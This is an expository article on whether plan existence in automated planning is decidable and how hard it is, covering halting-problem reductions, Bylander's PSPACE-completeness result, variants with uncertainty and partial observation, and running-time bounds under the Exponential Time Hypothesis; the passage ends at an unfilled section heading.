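# Deciding Whether a Feasible Plan Exists, With and Without Randomised Algorithms

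## Planning tasks, halting and what it means to decide

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with choosing actions in advance. A planner is a program that takes a starting situation, a list of available actions and a goal, and looks for a sequence of actions that leads from the start to the goal. The plan existence problem is the yes-or-no question of whether such a sequence exists.

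For some kinds of planning task, an algorithm can always determine whether a feasible plan exists, although it may need a very long time. For other kinds, no algorithm can always do so, however fast the computer. Such impossibility results come from computability theory, the part of mathematical logic that Alonzo Church, Kurt Gödel, Alan Turing and others founded in the 1930s by defining precisely what a mechanical procedure can compute.

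### States, actions and plans

The usual way of writing down a planning task descends from STRIPS, a planner of the early 1970s. Erol, Nau and Subrahmanian, in *When is Planning Decidable?*, set out its parts exactly. A state is a set of basic facts, such as "the robot is in the corridor". Facts in the set are true in that state, and all others are false. An action has preconditions, which must hold before anyone can apply it, and effects, which consist of a list of facts to delete and a list of facts to add. Applying an action to a state S gives the new state

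S′ = (S − Del) ∪ Add.

A planning task consists of a start state, a set of actions and a goal, which is a condition on states. A plan for the task is a finite sequence of actions that leads from the start state to a state meeting the goal, with each action applicable in the state where it is taken. A task is solvable if it has a plan and unsolvable otherwise.

A delivery robot works in a building with three rooms in a row: an office, a corridor and a lab. The robot starts in the corridor, a parcel lies in the office, and the goal is to have the parcel in the lab. Seven facts describe the situation: three for the robot's location, three for the parcel's location on the floor, and one for "the robot holds the parcel". The ten actions are four moves between neighbouring rooms, plus a pick-up and a put-down in each room. "Pick up in the office" has the preconditions that the robot and the parcel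 are both in the office; it deletes "the parcel is in the office" and adds "the robot holds the parcel". The following sequence is a plan.

| Step | Action | Robot | Parcel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (start) | corridor | office |
| 1 | move to the office | office | office |
| 2 | pick up | office | held |
| 3 | move to the corridor | corridor | held |
| 4 | move to the lab | lab | held |
| 5 | put down | lab | lab |

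No shorter plan exists, since the robot needs one move to reach the parcel, two to carry it, and one action each to lift it and set it down. If the builders lock the lab and leave the robot no action for entering it, the task becomes unsolvable.

One can check a proposed plan mechanically by starting from the first state, confirming each action's preconditions and applying its effects in turn, and then testing whether the goal holds. Deciding whether any plan exists depends on knowing which actions are available, as John McCarthy pointed out in a short note, *Decidable problems as an AI tool* (1985). With the usual axioms for a world of stackable blocks, one can always work out where a block stands after a given sequence of actions, but one cannot decide whether some action achieves a goal, because the axioms don't rule out an unmentioned action that achieves it at once. A planning task as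 defined above fixes its actions, so "no plan exists" means that no plan made of those actions exists.

### Existence, search, cost and length

In practice, a planner has to return the plan itself, and often a good one. *Planning and Optimization* (Helmert and Röger, 2025) matches each of these tasks with a yes-or-no problem. Satisficing planning, which accepts any plan, corresponds to plan existence. Optimal planning, which requires a lowest-cost plan, corresponds to deciding whether there is a plan with cost at most a given number K.

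In terms of computability, most of the difficulty lies in deciding whether a plan exists. If a program could decide this for some class of tasks, it could be extended to find a plan by searching through all action sequences after a "yes", since that search would be certain to end. If the task also has finitely many actions, each costing at least 1, and the plan found costs c, then any cheaper plan has fewer than c actions. An algorithm can therefore find the cheapest plan by checking finitely many sequences, though this may take far more work than finding just any plan.

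The plan existence problem sets no limit on a plan's length, and adding one changes the problem much more. If the robot has ten actions to choose from, there are 111,111 sequences of at most five actions, counting the empty one, so one can check by brute force whether any of them is a plan. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) notes that the bounded question stays decidable even when the description language has function symbols, which can generate infinitely many names for objects.

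### Halting

An algorithm halts on an input if it reaches a stop state after finitely many steps. The standard model of computation is the Turing machine, which has a finite set of internal states and an endless tape divided into cells. At each step it reads the symbol in one cell, and a fixed table determines which symbol it writes there, which state it enters and whether it moves along the tape. Some Turing machines are universal, meaning they can carry out any other machine's computation when given that machine's table as part of the input.

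A program either halts on a given input or doesn't, whether or not anybody knows which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computability and Complexity* (2004) describes a machine that searches for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem and stops if it finds one. For more than three centuries nobody could tell whether such a machine would halt, until Andrew Wiles's proof of the theorem in the 1990s showed that it never would.

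The halting problem is to decide, given any program and any input, whether the program halts on that input. No program does this correctly in every case. *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (Hamkins and Nenu, 2024) gives the short proof that textbooks now use, which runs as follows.

1. Suppose there were a program H that takes a program p and an input x, always halts, and correctly outputs "yes" if p halts on x and "no" if it does not.
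2. Use H as a subroutine in a new program q. A program is a finite text, so one program can serve as the input of another. On input p, the program q runs H on the pair (p, p), which amounts to asking whether p halts when fed its own text.
3. If H outputs "yes", q enters an endless loop. If H outputs "no", q halts at once.
4. Now run q on its own text. If q halts, then H must have output "no" for the pair (q, q), and that output is false. If q runs forever, H must have output "yes", which is false as well.
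5. So H gives a wrong output on at least one pair, against the supposition. No such H exists.

The argument does not depend on how H works, so for each candidate it produces a specific pair on which that candidate fails. A different candidate may be right about that pair, but it fails on the pair built from its own q.

The encyclopedia entry, like most textbooks, credits the result to Turing's 1936 paper, but Hamkins and Nenu find that this attribution needs qualifying. Turing designed his machines to run forever, printing the digits of a number, and the word "halt" does not occur in the paper. He proved instead that no machine can decide whether a given machine prints infinitely many digits, or whether it ever prints a given symbol. The second problem is equivalent to the halting problem, since each translates easily into the other. Stephen Kleene published the self-referential argument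 about stopping in 1952, and Martin Davis introduced the phrase "halting problem" in 1958.

Davis's version of the halting problem differs from the modern one because it fixes one machine and varies only the starting configuration, which matters for planning. Hamkins and Nenu point out that if the fixed machine is universal, its halting problem is exactly as hard as the problem for all programs and inputs together, so fixing the program does not make the problem easier when the inputs can vary freely.

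### Deciding and semi-deciding

A class of yes-or-no questions is decidable if one algorithm halts with the right answer on every instance in the class. Erol and colleagues explicitly apply this definition to planning, calling plan existence undecidable if no algorithm halts on all possible start states, action sets and goals, even though some domains are decidable.

Semi-decidability is a weaker property that often holds. A class is semi-decidable if one algorithm halts with "yes" on every yes-instance and never does so on a no-instance, where it may run forever. Logicians also call such a class recursively enumerable, because a machine can list its yes-instances one after another. The halting problem is semi-decidable because an algorithm can run the given program on its input and output "yes" when the program stops. If the program never stops, the algorithm runs forever too.

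Plan existence is semi-decidable by the same kind of procedure, provided one can check whether a given sequence of actions is a plan. The procedure generates all sequences in order of length, starting with the empty one, and stops at the first that is a plan. Every plan has finite length, so the procedure will find one if any exists. On the robot's task it stops after at most 111,111 checks. If a task has infinitely many actions in a list that a machine can generate, this order fails because the procedure never gets past length one. It can instead work in rounds: in round n, it tries the sequences of at most n actions drawn from the first n on the list. Every possible plan is then tried in some round. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* calls the general form of this procedure unbounded search, which tests 0, 1, 2 and so on for some checkable property and returns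 the first number that has it, or runs forever if none does.

When the lab is locked, the enumeration just described never stops either, because the robot can keep moving between office and corridor, so there are always longer sequences to try. In a finite world, however, the search can stop at a fixed length. Seven facts allow at most 2⁷ = 128 states. If a plan passes through the same state twice, removing the actions between the two visits leaves a shorter plan. So if any plan exists, one exists with at most 127 actions, and a search that has tried every sequence up to that length without finding a plan can output "no".

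An infinite world has no such bound. Consider a depot of unlimited size, empty at the start, and a robot that can bring in two crates or, if at least two are there, take two away. The goal is to have exactly seven crates in the depot. A person quickly sees that no plan exists, because the number of crates is always even, but the enumeration does not use this fact. At each length k it reaches a new state, with 2k crates, so it never exhausts the possibilities. A user watching it cannot tell this case from one in which the shortest plan is a little longer than any tried so far. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* describes the same difficulty for systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switches, where one cannot say whether a planner failed because the task has no plan or because the problem is undecidable.

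Adding a parity test to the program would let it decide the depot task and many others like it. The failure of plain enumeration therefore does not prove that plan existence in infinite worlds is undecidable. Proving that requires ruling out every possible program, including those with far better tests.

By a theorem of computability theory, a class is decidable exactly when its yes-instances and its no-instances are both semi-decidable.

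One direction is easy. If an algorithm decides the class, changing it to loop forever instead of outputting "no" gives an algorithm that semi-decides the yes-instances. Swapping the two outputs before making the same change gives one that semi-decides the no-instances. Lecture notes from Harvey Mudd College use this swap to pass from a set to its complement.

For the converse, suppose program A halts exactly on the yes-instances and program B halts exactly on the no-instances. The decision procedure alternates between them, running one step of A, then one step of B, and so on. Every instance is either a yes-instance or a no-instance, so exactly one of the programs halts, after finitely many steps. The procedure outputs "yes" if A halts and "no" if B halts. The alternation is essential because A never halts on a no-instance, so B would never start if it had to wait for A to finish.

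The theorem implies that no program can confirm every case of running forever. Halting is semi-decidable, so if non-halting were too, the halting problem would be decidable. The same reasoning applies to planning. Enumerating plans eventually identifies every solvable task, so deciding plan existence for a class of tasks only requires a procedure that eventually recognises every unsolvable one. Where plan existence is undecidable, no such procedure exists. A plan is a finite proof that a task is solvable, but in an undecidable class no system of mechanically checkable proofs covers all the unsolvable tasks. If one did, a program could recognise every unsolvable task by enumerating candidate proofs, just as it enumerates plans.

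### Reductions

Most undecidability proofs use a reduction instead of repeating the self-referential argument. A reduction is a computable translation that turns each instance of a problem A into an instance of a problem B with the same answer. An algorithm for B could then decide A by translating each instance first, so if A is undecidable, B is too. The direction of the translation is easy to get wrong. To show that planning is undecidable, one must translate instances of the halting problem into planning tasks. Planning tasks can also be translated into instances of the halting problem, by asking whether the enumeration of plans halts, but this does not show that planning is undecidable.

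Reductions also compare decidable problems. Helmert and Röger reduce plan existence in finite worlds to the question of whether a plan exists within a cost limit. They leave the task unchanged and set the limit to c · (N − 1), where N is the number of possible states and c is the cost of the most expensive action. A plan need not visit any state twice, so the task has a plan if and only if it has one within this limit. For the robot, with every action costing 1, the limit is 127. Writing the limit down takes little time even when N is very large, so the question with a cost limit is at least as hard as plan existence, up to a modest overhead.

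### Classes of difficulty

Decidable problems can still differ enormously in practice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* contrasts two of them. Euclid's ancient algorithm determines whether two numbers have a common factor in a number of steps proportional to the logarithm of the smaller one. For chess on an n × n board, the known methods of determining whether White can force a win search through a number of cases that grows at least exponentially with the size of the problem. Complexity theory sorts problems by the time or memory they require as a function of the length of the input:

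- **P**: an algorithm solves the problem in a number of steps polynomial in the input length.
- **NP**: every yes-instance has a proof of polynomial length that an algorithm can check in polynomial time.
- **PSPACE**: an algorithm solves the problem with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs.
- **EXPTIME**: an algorithm solves the problem in at most exponentially many steps.
- **EXPSPACE**: an algorithm solves the problem with at most an exponential amount of memory.

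Each class contains the ones above it, and every problem in any of them is decidable. In planning, the input is the description of the task, which can be very short compared with the world it describes. A hundred facts, for example, allow 2¹⁰⁰ states, more than 10³⁰. The shortest plan can be exponentially longer than the description, so a plan can't always serve as the short proof that the definition of NP requires. Plan existence in finite worlds is complete for PSPACE, which means it is in that class and is as hard as any problem in it.

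### Two-counter machines and Post's tiles

A direct translation of Turing machines into planning tasks has to represent a whole tape, so many proofs start from something simpler but equally powerful.

A two-counter machine has a finite set of control states and two counters, each holding a non-negative whole number. At each step, the machine tests which counters are zero. Depending on the result and its current control state, it raises or lowers each counter by one or leaves it unchanged, then enters a new control state (Rote, 2024, *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable*). Marvin Minsky proved in 1961 that such a machine can do whatever a Turing machine can.

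The simulation first splits the Turing machine's tape at the cell it is reading, so that the two halves behave like two stacks, piles of symbols of which only the top one is accessible. Each stack can be stored as a single number whose digits are the symbols. Putting a symbol on top means multiplying by the base and adding a digit. Taking one off means dividing by the base, and the remainder is the symbol removed. Counters can do this arithmetic with the help of a spare one. To double a number, for instance, the machine repeatedly lowers that number's counter by one and raises the spare by two, until the first counter reaches zero. This construction needs several counters, but two are enough if one stores the values a, b, c and d as the product 2ᵃ3ᵇ5ᶜ7ᵈ and the other is used for arithmetic. For example, the values 3, 1, 0 and 2 become 8 · 3 · 1 · 49 = 1176. Raising the third value by one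 means multiplying by 5, which gives 5880, and the third value is zero exactly when the stored number is not divisible by 5.

The numbers grow very quickly and the simulation is very slow, but speed does not affect whether a machine ever halts. It is therefore undecidable whether a given two-counter machine, started with both counters at zero, reaches its halting state. *A Semantic Approach to Decidability in Epistemic Planning (Extended Version)* (2023) encodes this halting problem as a planning task to obtain an undecidable planning problem.

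Post's correspondence problem, which the logician Emil Post introduced in 1946, looks nothing like a computer. An instance is a finite list of tiles, each with one word on its upper half and one on its lower half, and there are unlimited copies of each tile. The question is whether one can lay one or more tiles in a row so that the upper halves and the lower halves spell the same word. Take these three:

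| Tile | Upper word | Lower word |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100 |
| 2 | 01 | 00 |
| 3 | 110 | 11 |

The row 3, 2, 3, 1 is a match, since both halves read 110011100. If the upper word were longer than the lower one on every tile, no match could exist. As with plans, trying all rows in order of length finds a match if one exists.

Undecidability follows by reduction from the halting problem. A word encodes each configuration of a Turing machine, including its tape, internal state and head position. An opening tile puts the starting configuration into the lower row and leaves the upper row behind. The tiles are designed so that matching this configuration in the upper row writes the machine's next configuration into the lower row. The upper row stays one configuration behind until the halting state appears and special closing tiles let it catch up. A match therefore exists if and only if the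 machine halts. This construction assumes that the opening tile comes first, a variant Rote calls the modified problem, but further work on the tiles removes the assumption.

The problem is decidable with two tiles, but Turlough Neary proved in 2015 that it is already undecidable with five. *A detailed verification of Neary's PCP(5) construction* (Halava, 2026) works through both directions of the reduction. An accompanying proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, confirms that the constructed instance has exactly five tiles and that it has a match if and only if the original machine halts.

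*An Undecidability Proof for the Plan Existence Problem* (Achilleos, 2026) reduces Post's correspondence problem to planning tasks that concern what agents know or believe. In the first stage of a plan, each action adds a tile to the end of the row, and the state records the upper and lower words as two separate paths. One action then ends this stage. The remaining actions remove symbols from the ends of the two paths, one pair at a time, and the plan succeeds only if the symbols agree all the way back to the beginning. The tiles have a match if and only if the task has a plan, so an algorithm that decided plan existence for these tasks would also decide Post's correspondence problem.

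## Finite worlds, where plan existence is decidable but hard

The argument that limited the robot's plans to 127 actions works in any finite world: n yes-or-no facts allow at most 2ⁿ states, so a solvable task has a plan with at most 2ⁿ − 1 actions. Trying every sequence up to that length is hopeless in practice, since with ten actions there are 10¹²⁷ sequences of length 127 alone. A search over states does far better:

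1. Start a list that contains only the start state.
2. Take the next state on the list, apply each applicable action to it, and add every resulting state that is not yet on the list.
3. Output "yes" as soon as a state on the list meets the goal, and "no" if step 2 has dealt with the whole list without finding one.

No state enters the list twice, so the search ends with at most 2ⁿ entries. The robot's task has 12 reachable states, far fewer than the limit of 128, because the robot can be in any of three rooms and the parcel can be in any of those rooms or in the robot's grip. With the lab locked, only six states are reachable. None of them has the parcel in the lab, so the search outputs "no".

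For finite worlds, the remaining question is how much time and memory deciding whether a plan exists takes, which depends more on the worst cases than on the particular robot.

### A counter with a very long plan

In some tasks with n facts, even the shortest plan has 2ⁿ − 1 actions. An example is a task whose facts represent the digits of a binary number, with 1 for true and 0 for false. All digits are 0 in the start state and 1 in the goal. Each digit has one action, which requires that digit to be 0 and all lower digits to be 1. The action sets its own digit to 1 and the lower ones to 0, which adds 1 to the number. With three digits, the plan takes seven actions and passes through the states 000, 001, 010, 011, 100, 101, 110 and 111.

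| Step | Action for | State |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (start) | 000 |
| 1 | digit 1 | 001 |
| 2 | digit 2 | 010 |
| 3 | digit 1 | 011 |
| 4 | digit 3 | 100 |
| 5 | digit 1 | 101 |
| 6 | digit 2 | 110 |
| 7 | digit 1 | 111 |

In each state before the last, only the action for the lowest 0 is applicable, so there is only one route to the goal. With 60 digits, that route has 2⁶⁰ − 1 steps, about 1.15 × 10¹⁸. A machine that carried out a billion steps per second would need more than 36 years, although the task has just 60 facts and 60 actions.

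Plan existence can be easy to decide even when the plan is long. Anyone who recognises the counter knows at once that it will reach 111…1. Erol, Nau and Subrahmanian (1995), in *Complexity, decidability and undecidability results for domain-independent planning*, make the same point about the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, where computing the length of the shortest solution is quick but writing the solution out takes exponential time.

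*Algorithms and Limits for Compact Plan Representations* (2014) nevertheless traces the difficulty of STRIPS planning to long plans, which cannot serve as the short proofs that NP requires. If plan length is bounded by a fixed polynomial, the problem is in NP. Many planners translate a task into a logical formula and use a program to search for satisfying values. The formula needs variables for the action at each position in the plan, so in general it needs exponentially many variables.

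### Bylander's theorem

Tom Bylander proved in 1994 that plan existence for STRIPS tasks is PSPACE-complete. The first half of the proof shows that polynomial memory is always enough to decide whether a plan exists.

The search described above fails the memory test because its list can hold 2ⁿ states. With 60 facts, even one bit per state would fill about 144,000 terabytes. Searching for the midpoint of a plan avoids this by recomputing intermediate results instead of storing them. Let reach(s, t, k) be true if some sequence of at most 2ᵏ actions leads from state s to state t.

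1. If k = 0, check whether s and t are the same state or a single action leads from s to t.
2. If k > 0, go through all 2ⁿ states one at a time as a possible midpoint m. For each, work out reach(s, m, k − 1) and then, in the same memory, reach(m, t, k − 1). Output "yes" if both hold.
3. If no midpoint works, output "no".

The task has a plan if and only if reach(start, g, n) holds for some goal state g, because no plan needs more than 2ⁿ − 1 actions. For the three-digit counter, the top call checks whether 111 can be reached from 000 in at most eight steps. The midpoint 100 works because it is four steps from 000 and three steps from 111.

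At any moment the procedure is working on one call at each level, from k = n down to k = 0. Each call stores s, t and m, which take n bits apiece, along with a little bookkeeping, so the total is about 3n² bits. For 60 facts that is some 11,000 bits, or less than two kilobytes. But each call may make 2 · 2ⁿ calls at the level below, so n levels give up to 2ⁿ⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾ calls, which for 60 facts is more than 10¹¹⁰⁰. The running time does not matter for the proof, because PSPACE limits only memory.

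Helmert and Röger reach the same conclusion with a shorter proof. They write a program that picks each action by a lucky guess and remembers only the current state and the remaining budget. By a theorem Walter Savitch proved in 1970, any guessing program that uses memory f can be converted into an ordinary one that uses memory of the order of f². The conversion uses the midpoint recursion.

For the other half, take any problem that some Turing machine solves with a tape of p cells, where p is a polynomial in the length of the input. The translation describes the machine's situation with three kinds of facts: "the machine is in internal state q", "the head is at cell i" and "cell i contains symbol a". The start state describes the tape with the input written on it. For each line of the machine's table and each cell i, there is one action. If the table prescribes that in state q, on reading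 a, the machine writes b, enters state r and moves right, then the action for cell i looks like this:

- **Preconditions:** the machine is in state q, the head is at cell i, cell i contains a.
- **Deletes:** those same three facts.
- **Adds:** the machine is in state r, the head is at cell i + 1, cell i contains b.

If b equals a, the action deletes a fact and adds it back, which works because additions come after deletions. The goal is for the machine to be in its accepting state.

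At most one action is applicable in any state, so the only possible plan is the machine's computation. That computation is a plan if the machine accepts, and no plan exists if the machine rejects, runs off the tape or loops. The translation is also short. A machine with 10 internal states, 3 symbols and 100 cells becomes a task with 412 facts (two extra head positions mark the ends of the tape) and at most 3,000 actions. An efficient algorithm for plan existence would therefore give an efficient algorithm for every problem in PSPACE.

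### Restrictions that make the question easier

The hardness proof uses actions that delete facts, since a machine has to overwrite its tape. Without delete effects, facts only accumulate. If all preconditions also require facts to be true, then applying one action never blocks another. A planner can apply every applicable action in rounds until a round adds no new facts, then check the goal. Every round but the last adds at least one fact, so there are at most n + 1 rounds and the problem is in P.

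Many planners exploit this on tasks that do have delete effects. They ignore the deletes, solve the easier task and use the result to guide the search on the original task. If the easier task has no plan, neither does the original. For example, if the lab is locked, a robot cannot get in to deliver a parcel even when its actions delete nothing, so the original task is unsolvable too. However, the easier task can have a plan when the original has none. If a robot has one battery charge and needs it for two different jobs, the version without deletes lets it use the charge twice.

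Allowing preconditions that require a fact to be false makes plan existence NP-complete. Adding a fact can now permanently block another action, so the order and choice of actions matter. No action needs to appear twice, however, so a solvable task has a short plan that can be checked quickly. Even without deletes or negated preconditions, deciding whether a short plan exists is harder than deciding whether any plan exists. Erol and colleagues list deciding whether there is a plan of length at most k as NP-complete in this case.

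Another way to weaken the actions is to limit how many preconditions and effects each may have, but this helps very little. Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026) recount in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS¹₁* that Bylander showed plan existence remains PSPACE-complete with two preconditions and two effects per action, and also with one effect and any number of preconditions. He conjectured that a fixed limit on the preconditions would make the one-effect case easier. Jonsson and colleagues disproved this in 2014 by showing that two preconditions and one effect are enough for PSPACE-completeness.

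That leaves actions with one precondition and one effect, either of which may be positive or negative. Bylander's results imply that this case is NP-hard. Nobody has proved that it is in NP, or that it is PSPACE-hard. It would be in NP if every solvable task had a plan of polynomial length, so Edelkamp and colleagues looked for tasks whose shortest plans are as long as possible. They encoded the search as a logical formula in which one group of variables represents the actions, another represents a path, and a third is used to rule out any shorter path. They then ran a solver on the formula.

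With five facts, a shortest plan can have up to 29 actions, visiting 30 of the 32 states. With six facts, the maximum is 39 actions, visiting 40 of the 64 states, and proving that no shortest plan is longer took about two weeks on one processor core. With seven facts, researchers found a shortest plan of 50 actions but could not show that it is the longest. In a family of tasks that can be extended to any size, plan length grows roughly with the square of the number of facts. At 16 facts, the longest of these plans has 176 actions, compared with 65,535 for a 16-digit counter.

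Intuitively, plans here should be short, because actions that apply in many states tend to create shortcuts. An action with one precondition and one effect makes a change in a quarter of all states, since only two facts must have particular values, whereas the action for the counter's top digit applies in exactly one state. The bounds proved so far are much weaker than this intuition suggests. For tasks with at least 16 facts that meet a mild condition on the actions for each fact, Edelkamp and colleagues prove that a shortest plan has at most ¾ · 2ⁿ actions, which is still exponential. Even an example with exponentially long plans would not show that the problem lies outside NP, because solvable tasks might have short proofs of some other kind.

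### Action schemas with variables

People usually write schemas such as "move robot r from room x to room y" instead of listing every action, and a planner fills in the names. A schema can stand for a huge number of actions. With only two objects, a predicate with 20 places yields 2²⁰ facts, more than a million. In general, a description of length n can produce about 2ⁿ facts and so 2 to the power 2ⁿ states.

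Erol and colleagues proved that plan existence for such descriptions is EXPSPACE-complete, provided there are finitely many objects and no function symbols, since function symbols would make the world infinite. Membership follows from Bylander's theorem. One writes out all the facts and actions, which makes the description exponentially longer, and then runs the midpoint procedure on it. To show hardness, Helmert (2006), in *Tutorial on Planning and Complexity*, adapts the Turing machine translation by numbering the tape cells in binary. For example, the fact head(0, 1, 1) places the head at cell 3, and a single schema with n variables covers all 2ⁿ cells.

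The restrictions on actions affect complexity in the same order here, but one exponential higher. In the table, NEXPTIME is to exponential time what NP is to polynomial time, and NLOGSPACE contains the problems that a guessing program can solve with logarithmic memory.

| Actions allowed | Plain facts | Schemas with variables |
|---|---|---|
| with delete effects | PSPACE-complete | EXPSPACE-complete |
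| no deletes, preconditions of both signs | NP-complete | NEXPTIME-complete |
| no deletes, only positive preconditions | in P | EXPTIME-complete |
| the same, at most one precondition per action | NLOGSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |

With schemas, the usual relation between finding any plan and finding a short one reverses. Deciding whether a plan of length at most k exists is only NEXPTIME-complete, and so no harder than deciding whether any plan exists. A shortest plan can have doubly exponential length, which is too large a limit for a number k of ordinary size to express.

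These results treat the schemas as part of the input, but in many applications only the objects, the start and the goal change. A fixed schema has a fixed number of places, so the number of facts grows only polynomially with the number of objects, and Erol and colleagues show that plan existence drops back into PSPACE.

### Uncertain effects and hidden facts

So far each action has had one result. Suppose instead that an action can have several possible results, with no probabilities attached, and that the plan must reach the goal whichever occurs. The answer then depends on what the agent can observe while it acts.

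Suppose the parcel is in either the office or the corridor, the robot starts in the corridor as before, and "grab" and "put down" do nothing when there is nothing to grab or put down. A robot that can see looks first, then needs three actions if the parcel is in the corridor and the five of the original plan if it is in the office. A blind robot needs one sequence that works in both cases: grab, move to the office, grab, move to the corridor, move to the lab, put down.

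**Full observation.** When the agent sees the whole state after each action, a plan is a rule that assigns an action to each state. An algorithm can check whether such a rule exists by working backwards from the goal. It marks the states that meet the goal, then repeatedly marks any state with an action whose possible results are all marked, until nothing changes. A plan exists if the start state is marked. This takes exponential time, since there may be 2ⁿ states to mark. Michael Littman showed in 1997 that the problem is EXPTIME-complete. The complexity is higher than in Bylander's theorem because the plan must work for every possible result of each action, as in a game against an opponent. A 1981 theorem by Chandra and colleagues, which Helmert uses in the tutorial, shows that a polynomial-memory machine with an opponent solves exactly the problems in EXPTIME.

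**No observation.** A blind agent cannot react, so its plan is again a fixed sequence of actions. The agent has to track the set of states it might be in. There are 2ⁿ states and therefore 2 to the power 2ⁿ such sets. Haslum and Jonsson, in *Some Results on the Complexity of Planning with Incomplete Information* (1999), observe that each action turns a given set into exactly one set. Planning without observation is thus ordinary planning in a much larger world whose states are these sets. A plan may need up to 2 to the power 2ⁿ steps, but a set fits in exponential memory, so the problem is in EXPSPACE.

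Haslum and Jonsson show that it is also EXPSPACE-hard by reducing from the problem of deciding whether a pattern with exponents fits every possible word, which is EXPSPACE-complete. The pattern (a² ∪ b²)², for example, fits the words aaaa, aabb, bbaa and bbbb. They turn a pattern into a machine that reads a word letter by letter and may have several options at each step, then turn the machine into a planning task with one action per letter. The planner chooses the letters, and the uncertain effects represent the machine's options. A plan is a word that the machine does not accept whichever options it takes, so a plan exists if and only if some word does not fit the pattern.

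**Partial observation.** The agent sees only some of the facts. Like a blind agent, it must keep track of sets of states, but it must also prepare for every observation the world might produce. Jussi Rintanen proved in 2004 that this problem is 2-EXPTIME-complete. Problems in 2-EXPTIME can be solved in time 2 to the power 2 to the power of a polynomial. The same theorem of Chandra and colleagues explains the increase, because it shows that adding an opponent to a machine with exponential memory gives exactly this class.

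| Effects and observation | The search runs over | Class |
|---|---|---|
| definite effects, known start | states | PSPACE |
| uncertain effects, full observation | states, against an opponent | EXPTIME |
| uncertain effects, no observation | sets of states | EXPSPACE |
| uncertain effects, partial observation | sets of states, against an opponent | 2-EXPTIME |

Planning without observation is much easier under some kinds of uncertainty. Haslum and Jonsson show that it is only PSPACE-complete if the start state is uncertain but each action always has the same effects. The same holds if the agent has no information linking the facts it doesn't know to other facts. A planner can then store a short list of known and unknown facts instead of a huge set of states. The problem is also in PSPACE if the plan is limited to polynomial length, because a program can write down a candidate plan and check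 its possible executions one at a time.

### Running times and the Exponential Time Hypothesis

A complexity class such as PSPACE gives little idea of actual running times. *Time and Space Bounds for Planning* (Bäckström and Jonsson, 2017) gives explicit bounds in terms of v, the number of facts. Searching the state graph solves any task in time 4ᵛ, up to a polynomial factor, and in time close to 2ᵛ if the number of actions grows only polynomially with v. Their proof that no algorithm can do much better relies on an unproved assumption about a simpler problem.

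That problem is 3-SAT. An instance is a list of conditions on n true-or-false variables, each of the form "x is true or y is false or z is true", with at most three alternatives. The question is whether some choice of values meets all the conditions. Trying every choice takes about 2ⁿ steps. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that for some constant ε > 0, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(εn) steps. A stronger version states that the best possible running time approaches 2ⁿ as the number of alternatives allowed per condition grows.

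Assuming the hypothesis, Bäckström and Jonsson showed that for almost all the fragments Bylander had found to be NP-hard, no algorithm has a running time whose exponent grows more slowly than v, though one case rests on a separate conjecture. Assuming the stronger version, they showed that no algorithm decides plan existence in time 2^((1−ε)v) for any ε > 0, even when each action changes a single fact. Together with the upper bound near 2ᵛ, this made plain search through the states look almost optimal.

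In October 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the hypothesis. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the running time of both algorithms as

2^O(n · log log n / √log n),

which holds for any fixed number of alternatives per condition. The exponent grows more slowly than any constant fraction of n, so the stronger version of the hypothesis is false too. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, checked the statement that OpenAI had verified in Lean and found that it correctly expresses the intended result, with a somewhat weaker running time that is still enough for a refutation.

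This leaves both of Bäckström and Jonsson's lower bounds unproven, but it does not by itself give a faster planning algorithm. The proofs translate 3-SAT into planning, so a fast planner would give a fast 3-SAT algorithm. Using the new 3-SAT algorithms for planning would require the opposite translation, from planning tasks into formulas of about the same size. *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) describes this obstacle for a graph problem, and *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) notes that even a formula with n log n variables is too large for the new bounds to help. The obstacle is much greater for planning in general, since plans can be exponentially long. Even for tasks without delete effects, where v steps suffice for v facts, the obvious formula has a variable for every action at every step. With about as many actions as facts,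 that makes about v² variables, and the new algorithms would take longer on this formula than a plain search through the 2ᵛ states.

Slightly weaker lower bounds still hold under an older assumption. Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt conjectured in 1990 that satisfiability for formulas of length L has no algorithm with running time 2^(L^(1−ε)), for any ε > 0. The new algorithms are consistent with this, because √log n grows more slowly than any power of n. *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors* (2026) reaches the same refutation by a separate construction, which is also consistent with the older conjecture. Brunner and colleagues prove that, if the conjecture holds and a fast translation turns 3-SAT instances of size s into instances of another problem with size about sᵇ, then that problem has no algorithm with running time 2^(N^(1/b−ε)), where N is the size of its instances.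 They do not discuss planning, but Bäckström and Jonsson's translations from 3-SAT produce a number of facts proportional to s, so b = 1. The conjecture therefore rules out any planning algorithm with running time 2^(v^(1−ε)), but no comparable result replaces the sharper bound near 2ᵛ.

The completeness results in this section are unaffected because their proofs use algorithms and translations, without any hypothesis about running times.

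The refutation makes no difference to practical planning either. Even with the hidden constant set to 1, the fraction log log n / √log n is about 0.97 at a million variables, and the real constants are enormous. Szeider calculates that OpenAI's faster version only does exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, examines when the bound for Anthropic's algorithm becomes better than those of the best earlier methods. For formulas with as many conditions as variables, improvements to the construction lower this point from 2³³⁸⁵⁸ conditions to about 2⁴²⁰, which is still far more than the roughly 2²⁶⁶ atoms in the observable universe. For 3-SAT in general, the improved estimate is 2 to the power 8.6 billion, and Majdoddin proves that algorithms built on the same pattern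 cannot beat the earlier methods below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables, whatever their constants.

### What rests on P versus PSPACE

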